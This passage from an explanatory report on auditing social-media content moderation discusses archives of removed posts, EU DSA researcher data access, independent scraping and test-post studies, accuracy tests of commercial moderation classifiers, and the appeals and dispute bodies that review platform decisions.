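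The proposal also shows how experts could use an archive to check whether a company honours its commitments. Facebook created the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that gives binding rulings on disputed removals. If the board ruled that groups organising protests against quarantine rules must stay up, it could ask for an archive of every later action against such groups and appoint experts to check whether Facebook had complied.

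Much of the design depends on delaying access to the archives. Delay gives archivists time to redact, and false claims about a virus do less harm once most people have been vaccinated. It also lets a company start saving material during a crisis and decide afterwards who may see it. For the most sensitive archives, Bowers and colleagues consider waiting decades, and most of the employees responsible will have retired by then.

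This delay is a serious drawback for an auditor. If researchers could not see the effects of Meta's January 2025 changes until 2028, they could still write a good history of them, but the users affected would have gone three years without a remedy. The proposal presents the archive as an addition to faster data sharing, which an archive with a long delay could hardly replace.

The paper concedes other weaknesses. The first company to open its archive would expose its worst material while its rivals' stayed hidden. Approved researchers would probably come from elite universities and could become a clique. East Germany's poison cabinets are an awkward precedent, because the state used them to keep Western writing from its own scholars.

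### Lumen, a partial archive in use

Lumen, a project at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, has for years collected requests to remove material from the web. Many are copyright complaints, which companies such as Google, Twitter and Wikipedia pass on. In 2021, when Bowers and colleagues were writing, Lumen held more than 10 million notices and was adding thousands a day. Unlike the archive they propose, Lumen does not depend on strict access controls.

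Researchers have used the database to find mistakes. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield drew on its records for the study described earlier, which found questionable legal claims in 28% of copyright requests to Google's web search. The law professor Eugene Volokh used it to study fraudulent notices. The *Wall Street Journal* used it to investigate links that Google had suppressed after copyright complaints, and shared its results with the company. Google then reportedly restored more than 52,000 improperly removed links.

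Lumen stores the complaint rather than the disputed material. This can be enough for web search, because Google removes only its link to the page. The notice gives the page's address, and if the page is still up, a researcher can compare it with the claim. When a social media filter removes a post on its own, there is no complaint to store and no page left to check. Lumen is good evidence that access to individual decisions reveals errors that totals don't show, but an equivalent for social media would have to store the posts themselves.

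### The EU's route to public data

Platforms had little commercial reason to build such archives voluntarily. Article 40 of the DSA instead gives researchers a legal claim to data held by the largest platforms and search engines. It provides one route to public data and another to internal data.

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. A researcher applies to the platform. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to keep the data secure. She must also need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content and threats to elections, public health or freedom of expression. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. If it refuses, she can complain to a national regulator or the European Commission. The European Centre for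 Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the Commission looks for signs of a systematic breach and gives no opinion on individual cases.

Removed posts fall outside this route, as explained earlier, and Meta and TikTok require researchers to erase any copies they saved before the removal.

Enforcement has begun with this route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analyse the decision, which Republicans in the US House of Representatives published in redacted form. The Commission found that X had interpreted the eligibility conditions too narrowly, handled applications badly, set data quotas too low and forbidden researchers to collect public posts by their own means. It did not find a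 breach over how long access lasted.

For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications for access to posts that anyone could read on its website, and it approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission of only three employees who worked on them, all part-time. X sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month but required them to answer its questions within two weeks. The decision also established that a platform may not refuse public data just because a researcher has no institution or lives outside the EU.

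In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the same duty. In the comparison described earlier, Bekavac and Mayer measured how much those companies' research interfaces leave out. They used two test accounts that favoured political content. One browsed TikTok's recommended videos from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and the other browsed Instagram's Explore feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. Their software recorded everything the platforms sent to the browser, more than 4,000 posts over 200 hours. The official interfaces returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

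The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since dropped. Researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49.35% of the posts the test account saw. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024, before their Instagram collection began, and to 100 a year later. These limits would exclude 11.45% and 2.47% of the same posts, so most of the gap due to account size has closed.

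A new TikTok video can also take up to 48 hours to reach the research interface, so one that TikTok removes on its first day may never appear there. The interface also excludes live broadcasts and Stories, which are posts designed to disappear after a short time.

The audit's headline figure for missing metadata, up to 83%, is also old. It comes from a July 2023 comparison by other researchers, who found that TikTok's research interface offered 32 data fields and its website 186. Bekavac and Mayer's own comparison used a single Instagram post. The browser received 236 fields and the research interface supplied 100, so 58% were missing. Many fields probably have no research value, but one of the missing ones is called "integrity_review_decision", which suggests that Meta sends users' browsers some information about its moderation decisions and withholds it from researchers.

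### The EU's route to internal data

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to use Article 40(4), which covers data that the public cannot see. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure.

1. The researcher consults a catalogue of internal data that each platform must publish. The catalogue need not be complete, and she can ask for data it does not list.
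2. She applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, either in her own country or in the one where the platform has its EU base. She must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish her results free of charge. She must also explain why she needs the data, and why other sources would not do if the data is available elsewhere.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
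4. The request sets the dates and conditions of access. The coordinator can insist on a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which researchers analyse data under individual logins and the operator logs what they do.
5. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial interests can justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal.
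6. If the platform disputes the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

A recital in the delegated act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how a law is read, lists "archives or repositories documenting moderated content" among the data researchers can request. The European Commission also says that platforms should not make these researchers delete or refresh their data unless the coordinator's request includes that requirement. A researcher who obtained removed posts this way would not have to follow the erasure rules that come with the public interfaces.

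This comes close to a closed archive with vetted readers, secure premises and a public official who decides on admission. But the right to request archived material does not oblige a platform to keep it. Under the delegated act, a platform may claim that it lacks the data because the data does not exist, and the coordinator is to check whether the platform has substantiated that claim. A platform that has routinely deleted the posts can truthfully make this claim.

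The timetable adds to this problem. After the coordinator's 80 working days, the platform has up to 5 to request mediation, which can take up to 20 more to start and 40 to complete. The total is 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the time spent on the platform's request for changes. The platform has less reason to keep a removed post after the six-month appeal period. A post removed on the day a researcher applied could therefore be gone before a disputed request was settled, and none of the steps above requires the platform to preserve it in the meantime.

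Few researchers have tried this route. By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, and were still assessing them, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. They gave this figure at a meeting almost seven months after the route opened. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes the meeting as a way to help launch the first requests. According to Windwehr (2026), a member of the German regulator's advisory board, that regulator had received nine applications by February, but the applicants withdrew most of them because they could seek the same data through the platforms' public interfaces.

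*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is one team's account of having its application for TikTok data rejected. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal became available. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It had failed on five of seven points, including proof of the team's status as vetted researchers, independence from commercial interests, and security. Two team members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so inexperience alone does not explain the result.

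In an undated note, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish law firm Matheson expected the Irish regulator to issue a reasoned request soon. There seems to be no public report yet of a researcher receiving internal data by this route, let alone removed posts.

Even a successful applicant would get less than an archive. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says the data must be limited in scope and both necessary and proportionate to the research. Those conditions suit a study of, say, removed posts about one election, but not a standing collection that later researchers could use for other questions.

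The platform also supplies the data about itself. A European Commission representative acknowledged this weakness at a meeting in Paris, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, and recommended checking the data against other sources, such as transparency reports and court documents. For removed posts, a researcher could compare the number of files she received with the platform's filings in the public database. If the filings were complete, she would notice that a tenth of the files were missing, but not that the platform had sent the right number of files and carefully chosen which ones to include.

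### Privacy, recirculation and legal exposure

Many removed posts were meant for friends or family. Bowers and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old who posts something hateful, regrets it and deletes it, but an archive keeps it indefinitely. Removing names helps, but people may still be identified if journalists quoted their posts, or as identification techniques improve over the years that an archive lasts. Redaction also removes context, such as who was speaking to whom, that a researcher may need to judge whether the removal was right. Bowers and colleagues do not foresee any technique that would make the material safe to publish and still useful, so they restrict access to it.

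EU law resolves part of the privacy objection. The European Commission states in the delegated act that Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on platforms, which gives them a legal basis under data protection law to share personal data for an approved request. This removes a standard reason for refusing, but it does not clearly allow a platform to store millions of posts for years in case somebody asks, and the British regulator warns against keeping personal data just in case. A general archive would probably need a law that sets a retention period.

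The risk that removed material will circulate again is easier to control. Someone could leak it, and extremists might try to get their posts into the archive as a trophy. A secure system that blocks downloads makes leaks less likely, and delaying researchers' access makes propaganda less useful by the time it could leak. Wrongly removed posts, which auditors most want to find, would mostly do little harm if they leaked, apart from the breach of privacy, but nobody can separate them from the rest before the audit.

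Legal exposure is harder to manage because a company cannot limit it alone. The archive could contain material that infringes copyright or that later laws make riskier to hold, and it would have to exclude images of child abuse. Litigants could sue to open the files early. Bowers and colleagues concede that, in terms of legal risk, creating any archive may be irrational for a company. Their remedies include custody by an outside library, separate archives for different regions and "safe harbour" laws to protect those who store the material. Legislators would have to pass those laws, and without them much of the risk would shift from the platform to the library.

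Governments might also use an archive to identify and punish people for what they said. The proposal therefore calls for clear limits on access by police and intelligence agencies. But Human Rights Watch wants investigators to have access, because otherwise the footage cannot help to convict anyone. If access required a court order, independent courts could tell a war crimes case from the pursuit of a dissident, but a platform operates in many countries where the courts are not independent. Keeping evidence of atrocities in a separate archive, with its own custodian and rules, would avoid making one institution serve both research and criminal investigation.

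Bowers and colleagues also suggest that an archive could begin without the platforms' permission, with users donating copies of harmful posts they come across and librarians curating the collection. However, the archive would contain only what volunteers saw and saved before the filter removed it.

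## The view that outsiders should test the filter without the platform's help

When a platform gives an auditor removed posts, it may have picked the ones that make its filter look best. It cannot choose which posts she saves herself before the filter removes them, or which posts she writes to test the filter. Supporters of independent testing therefore value a little evidence gathered in these ways above a large amount that the platform supplies.

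A company's own test can mislead even when the company reports it honestly. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, makes Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw's published scores for Perspective, 0.97 to 0.99, mean that it almost always rates a toxic comment as more toxic than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar score on a collection of comments that Jigsaw had published, but scores between 0.70 and 0.83 on three other collections.

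Independent tests also work on organisations that would never cooperate. One of the main methods was first used on a large scale to study Chinese censorship.

### Saving posts before they disappear

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, relied on software that could collect posts faster than human censors could read them. Their procedure had four steps:

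1. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and defined each by a set of keywords.
2. Their software downloaded matching posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, if possible before a censor had seen them.
3. It returned to each post's address repeatedly to check whether the post was still there.
4. They compared the posts that had disappeared with those that remained.

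About 13% of the posts disappeared, most of them within a day. Many sites replaced the missing post with a notice, which helped the researchers tell censorship from a technical fault.

The saved texts showed that censors removed posts about protests and other events that might bring crowds together, whether the posts supported or attacked the government. Contrary to a common belief, harsh criticism of the government was no more likely to be removed than other posts. During bursts of discussion about crowd-forming events, the share of posts censored was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

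*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* applied the same idea to Facebook, using data from CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that gave outsiders bulk access to public posts. Every day, software checked for new posts from 2,551 US news sources and rechecked older ones. When the researchers checked again in September 2021, 10,811 of the just over two million posts published between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021 had disappeared, about a third of them because their entire page was gone.

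The study measured how quickly Facebook removed posts, not whether its removals were correct. Posts collected 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. Before the Capitol riot, the typical removed post was last seen 21 hours after publication, and the study estimates that removal prevented only 21% of the engagement such posts would have received. On 11 January Facebook announced that it would remove content with the slogan "Stop the Steal", and it then began deleting much older posts. In the following days, removing posts more than 30 hours old prevented less than 1% of their expected engagement.

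Recall, as defined earlier, counts all these removals as successes. But if nearly everyone who was going to see a post has already seen it, removing it is little better than missing it. A platform's totals do not distinguish a post deleted after ten minutes from one deleted after a week, so outsiders who record when posts are removed provide information that even an accurate recall figure omits.

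The Facebook study could not show how many removals were wrong because its data lacked images and videos. A study designed to measure this could save them, have people judge both the missing posts and a sample of those still up, and estimate precision and recall for the posts it collected. The researchers recommend this kind of archiving, with hourly checks during the day.

Frequent checks would also reduce the study's bias towards slow removals. Suppose posts appear evenly through the day and the software checks once every 24 hours. It has one chance in four of recording a post that lasts six hours, and one in 24 of recording a post that lasts an hour. An auditor could compensate by counting each six-hour post four times, if she knew how long it had lasted. She can't do this for a post that the filter blocks at upload, because it never appears in her data. Facebook claimed at the time that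 it deleted up to 90% of violations before anyone was likely to have seen them. If so, this method misses most of what the filter does.

### Who deleted the post?

Users also delete their own posts, and outsiders often can't tell these deletions from removals by the platform. Witt (2019), in *A New Black Box Methodology*, collected nearly 5,000 Instagram images of women's bodies that the rules did not explicitly prohibit, and checked a month later whether they were still available. About 22% were gone. Users may have deleted some or all of these themselves, so Instagram could have removed anywhere from 0% to 22% of the images. Some of its removals could also have been justified on other grounds, such as copyright.

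In Witt's sample, images of underweight women disappeared most often, at 24%, compared with 17% for the middle group and 11% for overweight women. This is evidence against many users' belief that Instagram was more tolerant of pictures of thin women, but it is not conclusive, because the groups may also differ in how often they delete their own pictures.

Even a small share of voluntary deletions can badly distort an estimate of the filter's precision. Suppose 1,000 posts disappear. The filter removed 900, including 90 harmless posts it should have left up, and users deleted the other 100, which were all harmless. An auditor who attributes every disappearance to the filter will count 190 harmless posts among the 1,000 and report an error rate of 19%, when the true rate is 10%.

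The researchers studying Facebook looked for patterns that would distinguish its deletions from those by publishers. About 90% of the posts removed in the weeks before the riot were last seen within 30 hours of publication, after which removals slowed sharply. The pattern held across pages, which suggests a common process at Facebook rather than hundreds of separate decisions by publishers. The researchers also contacted the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which confirmed that it deletes its own posts about missing children once they are found. Its 185 deleted posts had lasted 7.3 days on average, compared with 2.7 days for all deleted posts in the study. There is good evidence that Facebook removed most of the deleted posts, but it does not show who removed any particular one.

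Some sites provide better clues because they leave a notice where content used to be. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) describes studies that use these notices. Whether a video is marked "removed" or "disabled" can indicate whether the user or the platform acted. On Pornhub, researchers recorded new videos at upload and checked them after an hour, a day, a week and a month. They found that the site disabled some videos, although its moderation policies do not mention disabling. On Telegram, half of the channels that one researcher was following disappeared within three months, most often those selling drugs. Users were discussing back-up channels as a way to survive removal, which suggests that the platform removed the channels and that the sellers had not simply lost interest.

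### Access that platforms can withdraw

Platforms have a great deal of control over whether outsiders can collect new evidence, though little over what they have already collected. Since 2023 researchers have lost several free data interfaces that this work depended on. Meta closed CrowdTangle a little over two months before the 2024 US elections. Rogers describes its replacement, the Meta Content Library, as still in its infancy and too convoluted to access in time for the vote. The researchers in his volume could not use the new EU rights of access either. They turned instead to marketing databases, accounts that simulated ordinary users, and scraping (copying web pages automatically).

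Auditors who scrape a platform don't have to rely on its official interface, but the platform can retaliate. *After deplatforming*, by de Keulenaar and Kisjes, proposes daily archives of posts that a platform may soon remove, judging by its own policies. The paper warns that such work remains vulnerable to changes in data interfaces and to reprisals for scraping. The European Commission's decision against X, described earlier, offers some protection in the EU because it treated a ban on independent collection of public posts as a breach of the law, but it does not help with posts that were never public.

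### Submitting test posts

An auditor can observe what happens at upload if she submits the post herself. Witt takes the general method from Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren's 2017 article *Black Box Tinkering*. Without needing any explanation from the company, the tester records what goes into the moderation system and what comes out, and infers from the differences how the system decides. Witt used other people's images as inputs, but a tester who supplies her own knows exactly what she submitted and that she did not delete it.

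King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, tested censorship on 100 Chinese social media sites by submitting their own posts. They used 200 accounts and 1,200 unique posts, according to *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, a summary by PDEL, a University of California research lab. The researchers randomly assigned different types of post to the accounts, so if posts about protests disappeared more often than posts about policy, the difference was unlikely to come from who had posted them or where. To avoid detection, they checked the results from computers around the world.

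A post on these sites could meet one of five fates. It could:

- appear and stay up
- appear and then be deleted
- wait for review and then appear
- wait for review and never appear
- lead the site to block the account.

The earlier study could observe only the first three. The experiment covered all five and found that two-thirds of the sites held some posts for automated review. This review relied largely on keywords and was poor at identifying what the government wanted to suppress, so human censors had to correct it. The experiment supported the earlier study's main conclusion but also showed that the study had missed a stage of filtering.

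The researchers also built their own social media site inside China. They rented a server, installed widely used forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy government requirements. The software could hold posts for review based on keywords, the user's internet address or their previous posts. Interviews with censors had been risky and gave only partial information, whereas the support staff were paid to answer such questions.

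Test posts are less useful for estimating how many removals are wrong. In the example from the first section, the filter wrongly removed 1,800 of 980,000 harmless posts, or about one in 544. A tester who submitted 1,200 ordinary harmless posts to that platform could expect about two wrongful removals, far too few for a reliable estimate. She would see more mistakes if she submitted difficult cases, such as news footage of an attack or a slur that its targets have reclaimed. But to calculate from those results how many of the platform's 18,000 removals were wrong, she would need to know how common each kind of case is among real uploads. A filter that considers a user's history may also treat a tester's new accounts differently from established ones.

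Testing for the two kinds of error also raises different ethical problems. A test for wrongful removals uses posts that break no rules, so it does little harm whether or not the filter removes them. A test for misses requires a post that breaks the rules, and other people will see it if the filter fails. A hateful test post may reach the people it insults. If the filter catches the post and passes it to a human reviewer, the reviewer has to read it. Testing with images of child sexual abuse would itself be a crime.

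King and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and also made it a rule to avoid disturbing the system wherever possible. They wrote about topics that Chinese users were already discussing, including topics from censored posts, and did not open their own site to the public. They also withheld details of how they ran the experiment, partly to protect their large research team. These precautions reduce the harm, but they would not justify posting a credible threat or dangerous medical advice to find out how long it stayed up.

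### Testing moderation software in private

A tester avoids most of these problems if nobody else sees the test items. Several companies sell moderation software as an online service. A customer sends it a text and receives scores for categories such as hate or harassment, then decides what to do with the results.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. They used four existing collections of English texts that people had mostly labelled as hateful or harmless, with roughly equal numbers of each. The table gives error rates for two of the collections. The first contains long comments with mostly explicit abuse, while much of the hostility in the second is implied, for example through stereotypes.

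| | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implied: harmless texts flagged | Implied: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

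Google's service missed very little explicit abuse, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments. OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the implied hostility.

The services also reacted strongly to the names of groups. In one collection, which was partly machine-written, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic. Half of the sentences were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. In a second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for minorities with words for majorities and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for most minorities raised the score, with the most consistent effect for gay, transgender and other LGBTQIA+ people. Words for Latino people often lowered it. This test is particularly useful because it shows the effect of changing one word without anyone having to decide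 whether the sentence is hateful.

The error rates in the table depend on such decisions. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 supposed mistakes from two of the collections. Depending on the service, they judged that 2 to 13% of the supposedly harmless texts it had flagged were hateful, and that 7 to 12% of its supposed misses were harmless. They were unsure about another 9 to 18%. Some of the services' measured errors therefore come from wrong or disputed labels.

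Auditors also can't easily predict from these tests how often a filter would be wrong on a real platform. On the explicit comments, Amazon's error rates imply a precision of about 92%, because half of the test comments were hateful. On the earlier example platform, only 20,000 of a million posts broke the rules. With the same error rates, the software would flag 18,380 of them correctly and 73,500 harmless posts wrongly, for a precision of 20%. The real figure would probably be higher, since most harmless posts are holiday pictures and small talk rather than heated comments, but the test cannot show how much higher.

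The service returns a score, but the customer chooses the threshold and may send doubtful cases to a person, as Jigsaw recommends. Such an audit can therefore show that a product is unsuitable for deleting posts automatically without showing that any customer has used it that way. The large platforms' own filters are usually not for sale, so outsiders cannot test them this way.

These audits are practical to repeat, although some services accept only one query a second and parts of the experiment needed two weeks of continuous requests. Auditors need to repeat them because companies can change their software without notice. Hartmann and colleagues also point out a gap in the DSA, which gives researchers a right to data from Google's largest services but not from Jigsaw.

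### What users report and what sites leave behind

People whose posts have disappeared are the remaining source of independent evidence. They may know about posts that the filter blocked at upload, and they can usually say whether they deleted a post themselves.

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, analysed survey answers from 909 social media users and more detailed descriptions from 207. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others. Conservatives often described removed posts that were offensive, misleading or hateful. Transgender users described posts that platforms had classed as adult although they followed the rules, and Black users often described posts about racism or racial justice. The paper concludes that removals of conservatives' posts were often consistent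 with the rules, while many removals of transgender and Black users' posts were mistakes or fell into grey areas.

The survey therefore shows that a group can lose more posts than others without having more posts wrongly removed. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because the researchers asked about removals that users disagreed with and had to rely on the users' own accounts of what they had posted. Someone who posted a threat may remember it as a joke. Users who never received a notice may have nothing to report, and a survey about removals cannot measure how often the filter leaves up posts it should remove.

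With data donation, researchers would rely less on users' memories, because users give them copies of their posts and the notices they received. The researchers can then judge the posts for themselves, which would settle many disputes over what a post contained. The donated posts would still not be representative, since people who feel unfairly treated have more reason to volunteer than people who know they broke a rule.

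Reddit accidentally provided something closer to a public record of removed posts. The volunteer moderators who run its forums, helped by automated bots, removed 4% of everything added to the site in 2020, and Reddit's own staff removed another 2%. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* reported in 2021 that posts removed by moderators vanished from the forum's main feed but remained visible to anyone who followed the links in the moderator's comment history. The comments often gave the rule the post had broken. If users deleted their own posts, the images disappeared completely.

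An auditor could have estimated a bot's precision by going through its comment history, opening each removed post and comparing it with the rule cited. The estimate would have left out posts that Reddit's staff had fully deleted and removals on which the bot had left no comment. To find rule-breaking posts the bot had missed, she would have needed a separate sample of posts that had not been removed.

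The same loophole left harmful images online. The Markup found at least one nude picture still visible after moderators had removed it because they believed it showed a minor. Reddit had tried hiding some removed posts from most users, but the trial ended after many moderators objected because they used old posts to investigate repeated abuse. Collin Williams, the moderator who noticed the problem, began sending users private explanations instead of public comments. This made the pictures harder to find, but it also removed the links an auditor would have followed.

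## The view that appeals and independent review are the best check

Supporters of this view think rulings on appeals are the best available check on a filter. The person who wrote a removed post knows what it said, often still has a copy, and has a reason to object if the removal was a mistake. If they appeal, someone has to look at the post again and rule on it.

Appeals avoid several problems with the other approaches. Nobody has to open an archive of strangers' posts, because each author decides whether to reopen her own case. She can explain what a reviewer would otherwise miss, for example that an insult was a joke between friends. She can also appeal when the filter blocks a post at upload. An audit only produces a number, but if she wins her appeal, the platform can restore the post.

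Appeals also bring up cases that nobody at the company selected. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5 to 10% of its draft opinions for internal quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often the higher court sent cases back. At least in that setting, internal quality control can apparently miss problems that an outside appeal catches.

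### Three levels of appeal

The first level is a complaint to the platform, which then reviews its own moderation decision. Article 20 of the DSA makes this free for users. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions this way in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

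The share of complaints that lead to a reversal varies widely between companies. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, based on the platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39.1% of these cases. The rate was 46.2% for TikTok, 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. These rates do not show which filters are more accurate, because a high rate can mean that the filter is poor, that the reviewers are generous or that users appeal only when they are sure of winning.

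The first level may not work well. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists complaint handling among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from auditors in the second year. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process does not let users explain themselves or add supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's users cannot supply the context that makes appeals attractive as a check.

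A user who loses an appeal can go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21, as can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists nine certified bodies in eight EU countries. Two of the article's five authors work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user normally pays nothing. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling. Few users get this far. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

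Meta's Oversight Board is separate from the EU system and covers only Meta's services. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board reviews selected appeals against Meta's decisions. Its recommendations on Meta's rules, unlike its rulings on individual posts, are not binding. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

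The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling. Standard decisions are in-depth reviews, and expedited decisions deal with urgent situations. Summary decisions analyse cases in which Meta reversed its decision on a post after the Board had selected it, so Meta can evidently recognise some of its mistakes when it has a reason to look again.

The Oversight Board can also question the rules themselves. In a 2026 case about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event, it upheld Meta's decision but found that the company should add an exception to its privacy rules. An error count would have missed this problem because Meta had applied its existing rules correctly. But the Board chooses its cases, so the share it overturns cannot be used to estimate how often removals in general are wrong.

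### What Appeals Centre Europe could see

The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is a certified dispute body that handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content, though it can open the link instead if the post is still online. Its experts then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. If the platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which is a ruling in the user's favour.

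The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions in the year, 7,378 of them (72%) by default. The table below divides these decisions by type of dispute. Its figure for defaults on suspensions is the total number of defaults minus those for the other two types.

| | Default decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
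| Platform left a post up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the defaults concern suspended accounts. In these disputes, the Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the short description from the user's profile. In some cases they may really have been unable to find it, since Eder and colleagues report that some platforms still struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems.

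Appeals Centre Europe began issuing default decisions because some platforms were not sharing the content it needed, according to its first *Transparency Report* (2025). YouTube, the extreme case, sent nothing between November 2024 and August 2025, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson replied in an October 2025 news report, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, that the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first items, so the privacy problem was solvable, at least between these two organisations.

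Winning a default decision may not help the user much, because the platform can ignore the ruling. The Centre receives messages from frustrated users every week, but has no consistent data on how often platforms comply. User Rights collects such data, and Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Courthouse News suggests that platforms that repeatedly refuse to supply evidence could increasingly attract regulators' attention.

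### Why these percentages are not error rates

The Centre's figures do not show that half of all removals are mistakes. The Centre inspected nearly 600 removals, and each reached it only because a user learned of the removal, cared enough to contest it and found the Centre, and the platform then sent the post. Each step can over-represent either mistaken or justified removals.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are wrong. Users take one in 200 of the wrongful removals to a dispute body, but only one in 2,000 of the correct ones. The body therefore receives 500 wrongful removals and 450 correct ones. If it judges them all correctly, it overturns 53% of the removals it reviews, even though only 10% of all removals were wrong. A much better or much worse filter could produce the same 53% if users appealed at different rates.

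The Centre's caseload depends heavily on who complains. Three organisations that work against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes it was able to review about posts left online, or roughly half. The mix of topics also matters, since the Centre overturned 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and 48% of those for nudity or sexual activity.

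Default decisions don't show whether the platform was right, because the Centre never saw the content. Platforms lost 59% of the cases the Centre reviewed, but 88% of all its decisions once defaults are included. Maynard finds that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and asks whether stronger cases reach this stage or platforms are too lenient towards themselves. Default rulings probably explain part of this result. At User Rights, 66% of decisions on content restrictions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

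Leaving out the defaults does not solve the problem either. The Centre decided nearly 1,800 disputes about removed posts and found 306 of the removals wrong after seeing the posts. The share of the 1,800 that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if every removal it could not inspect was correct, to about 84%, if none was. This range covers only the users who came to the Centre, a tiny fraction of those whose posts were removed.

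Platforms can misread appeals in the opposite direction. TikTok (2026) said it had reinstated fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025, and cited this as data on the accuracy of its moderation. According to ITWeb, it removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.36 million (4.8%). Like the complaint-based accuracy figures described earlier, this measure counts every removal that stands as correct, including mistakes that survived an appeal. The fact-checking charity Full Fact describes a probable example in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* TikTok's software removed a video meant to encourage critical thinking for allegedly breaking its rules on violent and criminal behaviour, and TikTok rejected the appeal.

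### How reversals limit precision

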